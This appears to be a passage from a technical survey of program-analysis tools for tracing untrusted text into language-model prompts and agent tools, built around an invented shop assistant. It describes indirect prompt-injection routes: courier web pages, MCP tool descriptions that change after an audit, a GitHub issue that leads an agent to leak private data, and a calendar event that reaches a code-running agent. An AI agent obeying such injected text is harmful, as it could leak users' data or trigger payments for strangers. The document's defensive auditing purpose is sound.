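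Like CodeQL, the PHP analyser Psalm has a taint sink for language-model prompts. A small analyser in the DeepClause project tracks taint through the conversation history that one model call inherits from an earlier one. Suppose the shop assistant made a second call in the same conversation to translate its reply, and the instructions for that call were all fixed text. A query that looked only at the new arguments would find nothing, even though the customer's first message would still be in the prompt. The analyser therefore has to carry the taint from call to call along with the history.

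### What 86 alerts established

BazookaMusic ran the proposed Python queries on a collection of public projects and had Opus, one of Anthropic's Claude models, read the code behind each of 86 alerts. An alert counted as a true positive if the source was untrusted and its data entered a prompt of the stated kind, even if the developers had intended the flow or an attack would not have worked.

By that standard, 84 alerts were correct, one was a real flow with a check that CodeQL did not recognise, and one was false. Counting the unrecognised check as a success gives a precision of 98.8%. This figure measures how many of the reported paths were real, while the "low" label on the user-prompt query, which produced all but three of the alerts, reflects how few of those paths a developer would want to treat as a flaw.

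The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. One repository, a collection of copied demonstration programs, supplied 38 of the alerts, all of which begin at an input box made with the Streamlit library. A research tool supplied another 17, which share a single source. More than half of the alerts therefore come from two projects and involve very few source models. The summary gives 83 user-prompt alerts, but the list below it has only 82. Because the exercise started from alerts, it gives no estimate of how many flows the queries missed.

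The false alert came from Ego-R1, a project with several classes named `GPT`, each with a similar `chat` method. Python code often doesn't declare which class an object belongs to, and CodeQL connected a web request to the `chat` method of the wrong class. That method belongs to a separate offline tool that the web service never calls, so no run of the program could follow the path CodeQL found.

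Opus and BazookaMusic disagreed about the alert with the unrecognised check. In a program that turns blog posts into videos, the name of a page layout enters the system prompt, but only after the program has matched it against a pattern or a list of known layouts. The pattern allows lower-case letters, digits and underscores, so it is a weaker barrier than the list and would admit a string of English words joined by underscores. Opus classed the alert as a real flow with a mitigation. BazookaMusic called it a false positive and decided against adding a barrier, because other programs do the same job with other validation libraries. The sample has only three system-prompt alerts, so counting this one as a false positive lowers the query's precision from 100% to 67%.

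The other two system-prompt alerts were in NewsBlur, a news reader. A user can describe what kind of stories to look for, and the program inserts the description into the system prompt of a model that classifies articles. The only check on the description is a 500-character limit. The alerts are correct, but the feature is probably meant to work this way. How much harm a hostile description could do depends on facts outside the data-flow path, such as whether the result affects anyone besides the person who wrote it.

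One of the least conspicuous alerts in the list, from the product-analytics company PostHog, arguably deserves more attention. An outside service sends PostHog transcripts and summaries of interviews, which the program stores in a database. Another part of the program later collects the summaries into a user message for gpt-4.1-mini. CodeQL followed the text into the database and out again, whereas the slice of the shop assistant could not make that connection and stopped at `read_note`. The interviewee is a third party who may never see the product, so this is a possible route for indirect injection, but the alert has the same low-precision label as one for a visitor typing into a demonstration chatbot.

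For a developer at PostHog, the alert is good evidence that an interviewee's words can enter that prompt, and the path shows where to put a check. The alert doesn't show how much of the transcript remains after summarization, or whether any sentence in it would change what the model writes. The developer would have to look at stored interviews to answer the first question, and run the model with and without the sentence to answer the second.

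## Recovering data flow that agent frameworks hide

CodeQL could trace PostHog's interview summaries into a database and back out because PostHog's own code wrote and read them. This is harder in programs built on an agent framework, where the developer declares which tools an agent has and which other agents it can pass a conversation to. The framework's code carries out the tool calls and handoffs at runtime, so much of the text in a prompt arrives by routes that don't appear in the developer's code.

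### Tools that no line of the program calls

Suppose the shop replaces its assistant with two agents, one for enquiries and one for refunds. The invented program below follows the style of OpenAI's Agents SDK, a widely used framework.

```
 1  session = SQLiteSession(customer_id, "chats.db")
 2  @function_tool
 3  def courier_status(parcel: str) -> str:
 4      return fetch(COURIER_URL + parcel)
 5  @function_tool
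 6  def send_refund(order: str, amount: float) -> str:
 7      return payments.refund(order, amount)
 8  refunds = Agent(name="Refunds", instructions=REFUND_RULES, tools=[send_refund])
 9  enquiries = Agent(name="Enquiries", instructions=SHOP_RULES,
10                    tools=[courier_status], handoffs=[refunds])
11  result = await Runner.run(enquiries, message, session=session)
```

Lines 2 and 5 are decorators. A decorator passes the function below it to another function, which in this case registers it as a tool.

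An analyser needs a call graph to carry taint from one function to another. The graph has an edge from each function to every function it may call. No line of this program calls `courier_status`. The framework calls it when the model's output names it, and then adds the courier's page to the next prompt. An analysis that starts at `fetch` in line 4 can follow the page to the `return`, but the call graph contains no caller that receives it.

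The handoff in line 10 is written as a list stored in a field, but the framework uses it to let Enquiries transfer the conversation to Refunds, along with text Enquiries has read. Both agents also read the conversation history from the session, passed as an ordinary argument in line 11, and add to it. No assignment connects what one agent writes with what the other reads. The session file can also carry text into later conversations.

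Giving the analyser the framework's source code doesn't fully solve this. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show a typical case from a popular open-source agent. The program looks up a tool by the name in the model's reply and calls that tool's `run` method. The target of this indirect call depends on a value that exists only at run time. They describe such calls as pervasive in agents. When their tool traces callers backwards from a dangerous operation in this program, it stops at the method containing the operation, because the call graph shows no callers for that method.

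Without these edges, a cautious slicer has to assume that each agent depends on everything passed to `Runner.run`, while a taint tool follows only the flows it has rules for. GitHub's user-prompt query could report `message` in line 11, but its rule for the input that starts an agent's run doesn't cover the courier's page, which enters after the run has started.

### How AgentFlow restores the connections

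Analysts of Android apps had a similar problem, because Android itself calls many of an app's functions. They dealt with it by building the system's behavior into their tools. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does the same for agents. Its tool, AgentFlow, has rules for 143 constructs in five Python frameworks. Each rule specifies how the framework interprets a decorator, constructor or argument.

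AgentFlow first finds these constructs in the code and then resolves aliases, which means connecting each use of a name to the object it stands for. In line 10, for example, it has to connect `refunds` to the agent that line 8 creates. That is easy here, but in a larger project the two lines may be in different files and use different names. AgentFlow relies on an existing analyser, YASA, for this step. It then writes out what it has learned as a list of facts, in the same form for every framework. For the shop's program, its rules give facts like these:

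| Code | Facts |
|---|---|
| `@function_tool` above `courier_status` | `courier_status` is a tool |
| `tools=[courier_status]` | Enquiries may call this tool, send it arguments and receive its results |
| `handoffs=[refunds]` | Enquiries may transfer control and a message to Refunds |
| `session=session` | The agents can write to and read from the same memory |

AgentFlow uses the facts to build three graphs with the same nodes, which represent agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and control policies. A control policy is a rule such as "a person must approve every email".

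- The component graph connects each agent to the parts that the developer attached to it. Its edges have no direction.
- The control-flow graph has an edge from an agent to each tool it may call and each agent it may hand over to. If a policy guards the step, the path goes through the policy's node.
- The data-flow graph shows where information may pass. It has six types of edge.

| Data-flow edge | Direction | Example in the shop's program |
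|---|---|---|
| Context | Prompt to agent | `SHOP_RULES` to Enquiries |
| Argument | Agent to tool | A parcel number to `courier_status` |
| Return | Tool to agent | The courier's page to Enquiries |
| Message | Agent to agent | A handed-over conversation to Refunds |
| Memory write | Agent to memory | Enquiries to the session |
| Memory read | Memory to agent | The session to Refunds |

Context, return, message and memory-read edges all end at an agent, so together they cover the ways text can enter its prompt. Text from the courier's page reaches Enquiries by a return edge. From there it can reach Refunds by a message edge, or by a write to the session followed by a read. A stranger who can write to the courier's page may therefore get text into the prompt of Refunds, the agent that pays out money, even though Refunds has no tool for reading web pages. An auditor who checked only the tools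 attached to Refunds would miss this path.

The graph over-approximates by including every transfer the declarations allow. It also represents each agent as a single node, so it assumes that anything entering an agent may affect anything leaving it. CodeQL and Semgrep, another common analyser, under-approximate instead. According to *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026), they never treat a model's reply as a source, so they miss any flow that passes through the model.

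AgentFlow's edges are also coarse. The return edge shows that the result of `courier_status` can enter an agent's prompt, but not which role the message will have or that the text came from a courier's website. That source is clear only from the code inside the tool, where Wang and colleagues say ordinary dependence analysis is still necessary. In exchange, the graphs are small, with a median of 208 nodes and 206 edges, and the median analysis takes 14 seconds.

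### A risk query that starts at the prompt

AgentFlow's graph records what feeds an agent, but its risk query runs from prompts to tools. It reports a prompt *p*, an agent *a* and a sensitive tool *c* if all three of these conditions hold:

1. A data-flow path leads from *p* to *a*.
2. A control-flow path leads from *a* to *c*.
3. An argument edge leads from *a* to *c*.

If refunds count as sensitive, `SHOP_RULES`, Refunds and `send_refund` meet the conditions in the shop's program. `SHOP_RULES` feeds Enquiries, which can pass a message to Refunds, which can call `send_refund`. Requiring a person to approve each refund would not remove the report, because a path through a policy node still counts under the published definition.

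The query can show whether prompt text could lead to a refund, but not who wrote that text. `SHOP_RULES` is fixed text written by the developer. A hostile instruction is more likely to be on the courier's page, but the query doesn't start there because the page enters as a tool result. To list what feeds Refunds, an auditor would have to follow the data-flow edges backwards from that agent. Wang and colleagues don't test that kind of query.

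Their other application is an inventory of the prompts, models, tools and memory attached to each agent. It lists the tools that could supply text, but it doesn't show where that text can go next because it comes from the component graph, whose edges have no direction.

### The search through 5,399 projects

Wang and colleagues ran the risk query on 5,399 public projects and flagged 238 of them, or 4.4%. Those projects contain 4,357 separate findings.

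| Framework | Constructs with rules | Constructs that carry data | Projects | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | 27 | 3 | 3,823 | 133 (3.5%) |
| CrewAI | 15 | 4 | 947 | 10 (1.1%) |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 48 | 12 | 442 | 63 (14.3%) |
| LlamaIndex | 22 | 7 | 146 | 27 (18.5%) |
| Semantic Kernel | 31 | 6 | 41 | 5 (12.2%) |

The two rows with the fewest data-carrying constructs also have the lowest share of flagged projects. People may build less risky programs with those frameworks, but AgentFlow may also capture less of what happens in them. Together, the two rows account for 88% of the projects.

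Two of the paper's authors read the code behind 100 reports and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the 27 errors, AgentFlow found a valid path but misjudged the tool at the end of it. Thirteen of those tools handled local files without writing or deleting anything, seven made read-only database queries, and five were calculators too restricted to run arbitrary code. The paths were therefore valid in 98 of the 100 reports, which is the more relevant figure for tracing where data can go.

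Some of the misjudged tools are also worth rechecking in a prompt audit. A tool that only reads files can't damage them, but it passes their contents to the agent. If an outsider can write to one of those files, the tool is a source of untrusted input, even though flagging it as a sink was a false alarm.

A check of 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow had not flagged also found nine risks AgentFlow had missed. The main causes were developers' own wrappers around commands or groups of tools, tools attached at runtime, custom code for coordinating agents, and LangGraph's way of connecting tools to shared state. The paper doesn't give the total number of unflagged agents with powerful tools, so the share of all risks that AgentFlow misses is unknown and may not be 9%. If the projects contained ten such agents for every report, missed risks would outnumber correct reports at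 this rate.

On a smaller set of 60 projects, AgentFlow recovered 1,222 data dependencies, while two simpler tools, Agentic Radar and Agent-Wiz, recovered none. Wang and colleagues give no error rate for those dependencies. The 98 valid paths are encouraging, but a path from a prompt to a tool may not include a tool return or a memory read. The accuracy of the edges that matter most for indirect injection is therefore still largely unknown.

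### Text that code inserts into a system prompt

AgentFlow does not show where in a prompt the text goes. Agent Audit (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026), a tool for Python programs, looks specifically at the system prompt. It reports user input that a program inserts there with an f-string (a template with placeholders), with the `.format()` method, by joining strings with `+`, or by adding to an existing string with `+=`.

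The original twelve-line shop assistant should pass this check because both of its system prompts are fixed text. If the developer added the customer's language setting to `system` with `+=`, Agent Audit should report it. GitHub's system-prompt query checks for the same mistake but can follow a value through several functions. Agent Audit's taint analysis stays inside one function and treats that function's parameters as sources, so it may flag a parameter that only receives fixed text, and it cannot trace a value that another function prepares.

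Agent Audit recognises 12 ways of declaring a tool. It gives a finding inside a tool a starting confidence of 0.90, and one in an ordinary function 0.55. In the taint analysis, a check that counts as a sanitizer multiplies the confidence by 0.20, so a finding inside a tool drops to 0.18, below the 0.30 threshold for showing it. Python's `isinstance()` counts as such a check, although it only tests a value's type. That may be enough when a tool needs a number, but it would not protect a prompt, because a malicious sentence is still a string.

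Agent Audit found 40 of 42 known flaws in a test on 22 small samples and raised six false alarms. Zhang and colleagues built the test set themselves. They group the flaws under code execution and injection, tool configuration, and data and authentication, and give no separate result for system prompts. The overall score is therefore little evidence of how reliably Agent Audit finds untrusted text in system prompts.

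Agent Audit also has a command that checks tool descriptions that are not in the developer's code, which a scan of that code could miss. The command connects to a running tool server, reads the descriptions without running the tools, and searches them for wording meant to override instructions.

### Working back from sensitive operations

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes AgentSecGraph, a tool that starts from operations such as running a command, writing a file or controlling a browser. It traces backwards from each one through nearby assignments and parameters, then builds a small graph of what it finds.

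Cui's opening example has three tools that run the same command. The first passes its input to the command, the second replaces the input with a constant, and the third contains an allowlist check. A search for the command would report all three alike, but backward tracing separates the second from the others and records the check in the third.

Most edges in these graphs have names that begin with "may". A `may_data_depend_on` edge means that a source may influence a value the operation uses, and a `may_guard` edge means that the code contains what looks like a protection, which may not work. AgentSecGraph keeps a path that has such a check and records the check with it, whereas CodeQL would drop the path at a barrier. Keeping the path suits an inventory of inputs.

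Cui ran the tool on 67 repositories and found 23,866 candidate operations. The tool recovered evidence that 9,821 of them (41%) depend on some source, and evidence of a possible protection for 3,075. It recognised a framework construct, such as a tool declaration, for only 749. So at least 9,072 of the 9,821 dependences come from code where it recognised no such construct, and some of these may start at a parameter that no model ever fills.

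The share also varies by type of operation. The tracer found a dependence for 84% of file writes, 11% of calls to external tools and 2% of browser actions. Cui attributes these differences to the analyser's rules and how people write such code, and warns against reading them as differences in risk. The tracer doesn't follow values through a whole program, so it may miss some dependences.

Separately, Cui reproduced 22 behaviors from 13 repositories under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was awaiting disclosure. The other 20 didn't count as vulnerabilities because of protections or limits on use.

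The 22 candidates were not a random sample, and a panel of five models had helped choose which candidates people looked at first, so multiplying 9,821 by one in 22 would not give a reliable estimate of the number of vulnerabilities. The 41% does not conflict with AgentFlow's 4.4%, because Cui counts single operations that may depend on a nearby source, while Wang and colleagues count whole projects with at least one complete path from a prompt to a sensitive tool.

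The standards for a positive result also differ. AgentFlow's auditors read source code to decide that 73 reports were correct. Cui required a reproduction and then considered permissions, protections and how people use the program, so under that standard some of the 73 might have been grouped with the 20 protected behaviors. Both sets of figures count paths that end at a tool or an operation, so they don't estimate how many untrusted inputs reach a prompt.

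### From the model's output to a dangerous call

Three other tools focus on what happens after the model replies. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMSmith, which searches frameworks for call chains that lead from a function developers use to one that executes code. It found 51 chains in 11 frameworks, though 13.7% of the chains were false alarms, and the work uncovered 20 vulnerabilities.

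AgentFuzz, the tool in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, takes the partial call chain that leads to a dangerous operation and has a language model write a request that might trigger that operation. It then runs the agent on the request, records which functions run, and revises the request. This gets around the missing edges, because a real run shows which tool the program called. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found 34 vulnerabilities in 20 applications this way and confirmed that all were exploitable. Like a dynamic slice, the method shows only the paths taken in its runs.

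TaintP2X (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a taint analysis that treats the model's output as the source. It found 27 of 35 known vulnerabilities. LLMSmith found 17 of the 22 it could analyse, and AgentFuzz seven of 12. In 4,772 public repositories, TaintP2X reported 101 paths across 75 projects.

In one step, TaintP2X uses a language model to decide whether each prompt contains anything a user could control, and drops the case if the prompt is entirely fixed. In one comparison, this step reduced false reports from 47 to 36, but also correct ones from 85 to 78. Dropping fixed prompts makes sense for a program that calls the model once. In an agent, however, the developer's opening prompt may be fixed while the framework adds a web page to the next prompt, so checking only the opening prompt could discard a path that an outsider can use.

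## Inputs that reach the model without appearing in the analysis

An analyser can follow its rules correctly and still miss some prompt inputs. Some of the text in a prompt never passes through the developer's code, and tool designers exclude some of the text that does because tracking it would make the results too broad to use.

### Gaps that designers choose

An analysis is sound if its result covers everything the program could do when it runs. Users tend to assume that their tools are sound. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues wrote in 2015 that every realistic whole-program analysis tool they knew of deliberately left something out (*In Defense of Soundiness*). They coined "soundy" for tools that over-approximate most language features but deliberately ignore a few that experts know to be troublesome.

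One such feature is reflection, which lets a program find a class or function by name at run time. If the program computes the name, the analyser can't tell which code will run next. Smaragdakis, a co-author of the statement, explains in lecture slides that assuming every possible class would be too imprecise. Many tools therefore consider too few classes, and can miss much of a Java program as a result. JavaScript's `eval` runs a string as code, and a practical tool may treat the call as doing nothing unless the tool can work out the string in advance. Tools also often ignore code that a program loads at run time, just as most taint tools ignore flows through libraries that have no flow summary.

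Livshits and colleagues defend these choices and list security analysis among the uses that can tolerate gaps. That is reasonable for finding bugs, where each correct alert is useful whatever the tool missed, but less so for an inventory of prompt inputs, which an auditor also uses to rule inputs out. Livshits and colleagues also ask researchers to state which features a tool ignores and to check how much real programs depend on them. A JavaScript tool that is sound except for `eval` offers little assurance if most large programs call `eval`. An agent analyser should likewise list the routes into the prompt that it doesn't follow.

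### Where the path leaves the code

The invented call below, in the style of OpenAI's Responses API, gives the shop assistant five such routes.

```
 1  response = client.responses.create(
 2      model=MODEL,
 3      instructions=load_template("returns"),
 4      input=read_note(customer_id) + message,
 5      previous_response_id=last_id,
 6      tools=[{"type": "mcp", "server_label": "courier", "server_url": COURIER_MCP},
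 7             {"type": "web_search"}])
```

The customer's `message` is the only untrusted text that the shop's code plainly supplies. The code refers to all other untrusted text through a name, an identifier, an address or a setting, and another system supplies the text itself.

Line 6 connects the assistant to a courier's server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for linking AI applications to outside tools. According to OpenAI's guide, the API contacts the server itself, fetches the list of tools, and puts the output of any tool call into the model's context. A path traced through the shop's code therefore ends at the server's web address. The API's response includes the list and each result, so the shop can log them afterwards, but nobody can find them by scanning the program. By default the developer must approve each tool call, but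 the model has already received the tool descriptions by then.

Tool descriptions contain more text than an auditor might expect. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, connected to 100 servers and collected details of 1,856 tools. The average tool had 55 tokens (word fragments) in its main description and another 100 in its parameter descriptions, so someone who read only the main description would miss nearly two thirds of the text. The study left out projects that generate tool definitions at run time, which are the hardest to check in advance.

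The text can also change after an audit. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server change its set of tools and notify clients. But *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

Nobody seems to have measured how often live tool definitions change. The public MCP registry, where clients look up servers, doesn't record them. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared the details it does record for 8,900 servers with more than one version. In 40.6% of them, the meaning or destination of an entry had changed at least once while its identifiers stayed the same. The most common change was a rewritten description of the server, which is separate from the tool descriptions in the prompt. More worryingly, 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan thinks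 most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed registry text for 89 days but also did not measure changes in live tools.

Checking a server's version number isn't enough to predict what its tools will return, either. *ProbeID* (2026) describes repeated calls to tools on 16 servers. From day 22 onwards, the same seven tools gave answers that differed from their original ones, although no server's recorded version had changed. One of the seven reports current conditions, so its answers are supposed to change.

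Kraishan also searched 14,353 servers for tool descriptions with hidden instructions to the model and found none. This is limited evidence, because the search matched known patterns and would miss disguised instructions. It also recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories that Kraishan downloaded.

### Templates and stored text

Line 3 loads the system prompt at run time, perhaps from a shared folder. A slice ends at `load_template` and the fixed name "returns", so it doesn't show the file's text or who can edit it. This is an inference from how loading works, but a similar route is documented for MCP, whose servers can offer prompts as well as tools (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026, *Unsafe by Flow*). According to FastMCP's documentation, OpenAI's API currently loads only the tools, so this route matters for other clients.

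The note in line 4 comes from a database and, unlike PostHog's summaries, may have been written by another project's code. If call-centre staff enter notes through a separate program, the code that stores them is in a repository outside the analysis, and the note can be traced back only to the database query. Even within one project, the code that writes the note may be hard to match to the code that reads it if the program chooses the table or file at run time. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists both database logic outside the repository and names known only at run time as limitations of its own MCP analyser.

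### History and searches on the provider's side

Line 5 passes the identifier of an earlier response. OpenAI's *Conversation state* guide describes this kind of storage, which lets developers avoid resending the whole conversation each time. The shop sends the new message, and OpenAI adds what came before, which may include a courier's page from the previous day. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default, but this limit doesn't apply to items in a stored conversation. A hostile page could therefore stay in a conversation after the shop has removed the code that fetched it.

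If the earlier call is in the same program, a cautious slicer can connect the two calls. A taint tool needs a special rule to do this, because the identifier contains none of the customer's or courier's words. If the program reads `last_id` from a database, both tools may miss the connection.

Logs may not fill this gap completely. OpenAI's API can compress a long conversation into a "compaction item", which is encrypted and not meant for people to read. An auditor would know that the item was in the prompt, but not whether a particular sentence from the courier's page had survived. OpenAI's agent framework can also replace a session's stored history with the compacted version, so the original wording may be gone from there too.

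Line 7 lets the model search the web. Anthropic's documentation confirms that its servers run some tools. For OpenAI, a reply in the developer forum thread *OpenAI Responses API to MCP Server Connection Problems* compares the MCP feature to web search and says it runs in OpenAI's internal tool loop. If search works the same way, the model writes the query, OpenAI runs it, and the results enter the context before the shop's program regains control. This sequence is an inference from the MCP documentation. If it is correct, line 7 alone would let in text from any site the search returns.

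### Inputs that select or displace text

Some inputs change the prompt even though their own text never appears in it. In the original shop assistant, the account tier selected the system prompt. An access token can similarly determine which tools the model sees, because the MCP specification allows a server to return only the tools that the caller's credentials permit. The tools available through OpenAI's older built-in connectors also depend on the token's permissions, so a customer who grants access to a calendar may add several tool descriptions to the prompt.

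A long input can also cause other text to be dropped from the prompt. A post in the forum thread *Conversations API* quotes a setting that drops items from the beginning of a conversation when it is too long for the model. With that setting, one very long message could remove the order details that a customer gave earlier. By default, an overlong request fails with an error instead. An older thread, *New tools for building agents*, quotes a version of the same setting that dropped items from the middle, so the provider can evidently change which text is dropped without any change to the shop's code.

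Document search probably has a similar effect. If a program puts the five best matches into the prompt, a new document that ranks third pushes out the one that used to be fifth. This follows from how ranked search works and is not a reported case.

The table applies the slicing and taint rules from the earlier sections, on the assumption that the analysed program contains the code that makes each choice.

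| Input | Effect on the prompt | Full slice | Typical taint query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account tier | Selects one of two system prompts | Keeps it | Drops it |
| Template name | Selects an entry from a table of prompts | Keeps it | Usually drops it |
| Access token | Determines which tool descriptions enter | Keeps it | Drops it |
| New document | Pushes another out of the search results | Keeps it | Can report its text, but not what it displaced |
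| Long message | Removes older messages | Keeps it | Can report its text, but not what it removed |

When a remote server or the provider chooses what the model receives, a slice can contain only the value that the program sends, and only if the slicing criterion covers that value. A slice on the instructions and the message alone would omit the token, the response identifier and the list of tools, because these are separate arguments. An auditor should therefore include every argument of the model call in the criterion.

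Most security analysers would be of limited help with these inputs. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 of them and counted 191 that analyse data flow and 60 that analyse control flow. It defines control flow as the order in which statements run, so even those 60 may not report which input selected a prompt.

### What studies of MCP servers trace

If the courier's server is open source, an auditor can continue tracing the path beyond line 6. Hou and colleagues built MCP-BiFlow to analyse server code in two directions. It traces a caller's arguments forward to dangerous operations, such as running a command. It also traces a tool's result back to any web page, file or log that supplied its content, which is the direction that matters for prompts.

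MCP-BiFlow first has to find the function behind each tool. It recognises 10 ways of declaring a tool and 16 ways of routing a request to one. Without this step, the number of confirmed findings in one test fell from 424 to 287. MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities, while the best existing analysis tool found 11 and CodeQL's default queries, which have no rules for finding these functions, found one.

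These figures are much better evidence about dangerous operations than about prompt inputs. All 32 known cases involve a request that reaches a dangerous operation. Eight also pass through a tool's result, but none ends there. In a search of 15,452 repositories, Hou and colleagues confirmed 118 paths in 87 servers, all ending in code execution, a database query or a network request. The study therefore gives no estimate of how many servers return untrusted text to a model. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) also focuses on paths from a tool's parameters to dangerous operations.

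MCP-BiFlow also excludes inputs used only for selection, by design. Its published taint rules cover assignments, fields, calls and returns, but not branches. It uses a language model to help judge doubtful sources, with instructions to drop any value that only routes a request. That makes sense for command injection, since a tool name can't carry a shell command. In a prompt audit, however, the name matters because it determines whose text the application's model will read next.

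Zha and colleagues' analyser, SCAN-MCP, looks for connections between tools that never call each other. In their main example, one tool writes files and another runs commands. The second blocks dangerous commands but doesn't inspect the files it runs, so a script written with the first can bypass the check. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, SCAN-MCP asks a language model whether one could supply something the other uses, such as a file or a database record. Ordinary code then discards any chain that has more than four tools or doesn't run from an untrusted input to a sensitive operation.

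Across 10,121 servers, SCAN-MCP reported 8,422 chains. Zha and colleagues tested the 20 that came from a sample of 100 servers and reproduced 19. When they ran only the last tool in each of the 19, the effect never occurred, which is good evidence that the tools were really connected. But SCAN-MCP's checks on the evidence for each proposal also removed real chains. Without those checks, it found 27 confirmed chains in the same sample, along with 69 reports that nobody could confirm. It also covers only one server at a time, so it would miss text that the courier's server returns and another company's tool then uses.

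### Toxic flow analysis

Toxic flow analysis starts from the tools installed in an agent system, whichever servers they come from. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, announced it with a preview in its MCP-scan tool. The method builds a graph of possible sequences of tool calls and labels each tool by how trustworthy its content is, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out. It then scores sequences that could lead to a security violation. Data recorded while the agent runs can supplement the graph.

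The announcement's example is an attack on GitHub's MCP server. An outsider posts an issue containing instructions, and an agent that reads the issue then leaks data from a private repository. Each tool works normally, and the danger comes from combining them in one session. The Model Context Protocol project's blog (2026) makes the same point about combining servers and describes a demonstration in which a malicious calendar event reached an agent that could also run code.

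For a prompt audit, the graph could show which installed tools bring in outside text and which tools the agent could call afterwards. It treats each tool as a whole, so it can't show which part of a result came from a stranger. The vendor, Invariant Labs, gives no detection rate or count of false alarms in the announcement, which calls the method the first principled approach to reducing the attack surface of AI applications. Zha and colleagues don't provide these figures either, because they left Snyk's agent-scan out of their comparison on the grounds that it examines deployed configurations.

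The graph's usefulness depends heavily on its labels, and the announcement doesn't explain how MCP-scan assigns them. MCP has an optional label for tools that deal with the outside world, and the specification's default is to assume that a tool with no labels does so. Of the 1,856 tools that Shi and colleagues collected, 1,531 had no labels. A scanner that followed the default would treat all of these as possible sources of untrusted text, including any that only read the developer's own files. Accepting servers' labels would shorten the list, but a malicious server can supply false ones.

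## Why a dependency in code does not show influence on the model

Suppose an auditor closes all of these gaps and has a complete list of the texts that can enter the shop assistant's prompt, including the courier's page. If the auditor then reports that the page "affects" the assistant, that could mean any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | For the courier's page | What would establish it |
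|---|---|---|
| Path | The code allows the page into a prompt | A slice or taint query, if its graph is accurate |
| Presence | The page was in the prompt for this call | A record of the full prompt |
| Observed influence | Changing the page changed this output | Repeated calls with the page changed and unchanged |
| Possible influence | Some page an attacker could write would change the output | One such page, though failed attempts can't rule it out |

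One of these claims can be true when another is false. When the courier's site is down, the prompt contains no page, but the path is still in the code. When the page is present, it may not affect the answer, as with the question about returning shoes. The account tier can influence the answer without appearing in the prompt, since it only selects a system prompt. A page that has no effect today may have one tomorrow, after somebody edits it.

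### The same gap in ordinary code

In the statement `y = x - x`, a slicer records that `y` depends on `x` because the statement uses `x`. But if `x` is a whole number, `y` is always 0. This dependence is syntactic, meaning that it follows from how the program is written. A semantic dependence exists only if a change in one part of the program can change what another part does. In *A Formal Model of Program Dependences*, Podgurski and Clarke (1990) proved that syntactic dependence, in its broadest form, is necessary but not sufficient for semantic dependence. A path in the dependence graph therefore shows only that influence is possible, although the lack of a path rules it out if the graph is complete.

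Mastroeni and Zanardini, in *Data Dependencies and Program Slicing*, give the example `x := z + y − y`, where `x` has a false dependency on `y`. An analyser could remove this dependency by simplifying the expression. Cancellation is harder to detect when it is spread over several statements, as in the program `y = x` followed by `y = y - x` from Cousot's *Abstract Semantic Dependency* (2019). Each statement on its own creates a real dependence on `x`, so an analyser that joins the two steps reports that the final `y` depends on the initial `x`, even though the final `y` is always 0. An additional analysis of linear equations would detect this, but nobody has comparable algebra for a language model.

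By Cousot's definition, the value of `y` at some point in a program depends on the initial value of `x` if two runs that start out differing only in `x` can produce different values of `y` at that point. Showing this takes more than one run, so from a log of one model call we can tell that an input was in the prompt, but not whether it influenced the output. Like the smallest slice, exact dependence can't be computed for every program, so Cousot's analysis over-approximates it.

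An auditor of an agent should also count it as a difference when one of the two runs never reaches the point of comparison. For example, if a sentence on the courier's page stops the assistant from looking up an order, that run has no lookup to compare with the other run's. Cousot's definition ignores such cases, though he notes that people in security often include them.

Mastroeni and Zanardini let the analyst ask which variables affect a particular property of the result. The value of *z* + 2*y* depends on both variables, for example, but whether it is odd or even depends only on *z*. Similarly, the courier's page might change the wording of a reply without changing which tool the model requests. An auditor who reports influence should therefore specify which property of the output the input affects.

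### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, turned the absence of influence into a security requirement called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the other group sees. To state this exactly, let *w* be a sequence of commands from all users, and let *P*(*w*) be the same sequence without the commands from group *G*. Then *G* does not interfere with user *u* if

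output to *u* after *w* = output to *u* after *P*(*w*)

for every possible sequence *w*. One sequence for which the outputs differ is enough to refute noninterference, but one for which they agree proves very little. A test that removes the courier's page from a single recorded run checks only one *w*.

Goguen and Meseguer do not assume that interference passes along a chain. The courier's page may influence a stored note, and the note may influence a later reply, without the page influencing that reply. This happens if the part of the note that came from the page doesn't affect the reply. A dependence graph would still show a path from the page to the reply.

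Noninterference is too strict a requirement for the assistant's whole reply, because the courier's page is in the prompt so that it can change answers about delays. It is more useful as a requirement on a particular action. The shop could require that nothing on the page changes which refunds it pays, and guarantee this by leaving refunds to code that reads neither the page nor any of the model's output.

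The definition also assumes a machine that always gives the same output for the same commands. A language model may not, so if its reply changes when a page changes, the difference could be due to chance. A tester has to compare how often each output occurs with each version of the page. Suppose the assistant requests a refund in 2% of runs without a page and in 5% of runs with it. The tester would need nearly 600 runs of each version to meet the usual statistical standards, which are a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

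### The missing flow summary

*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* writes the model call as

*o* = *M*(*T*[*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ])

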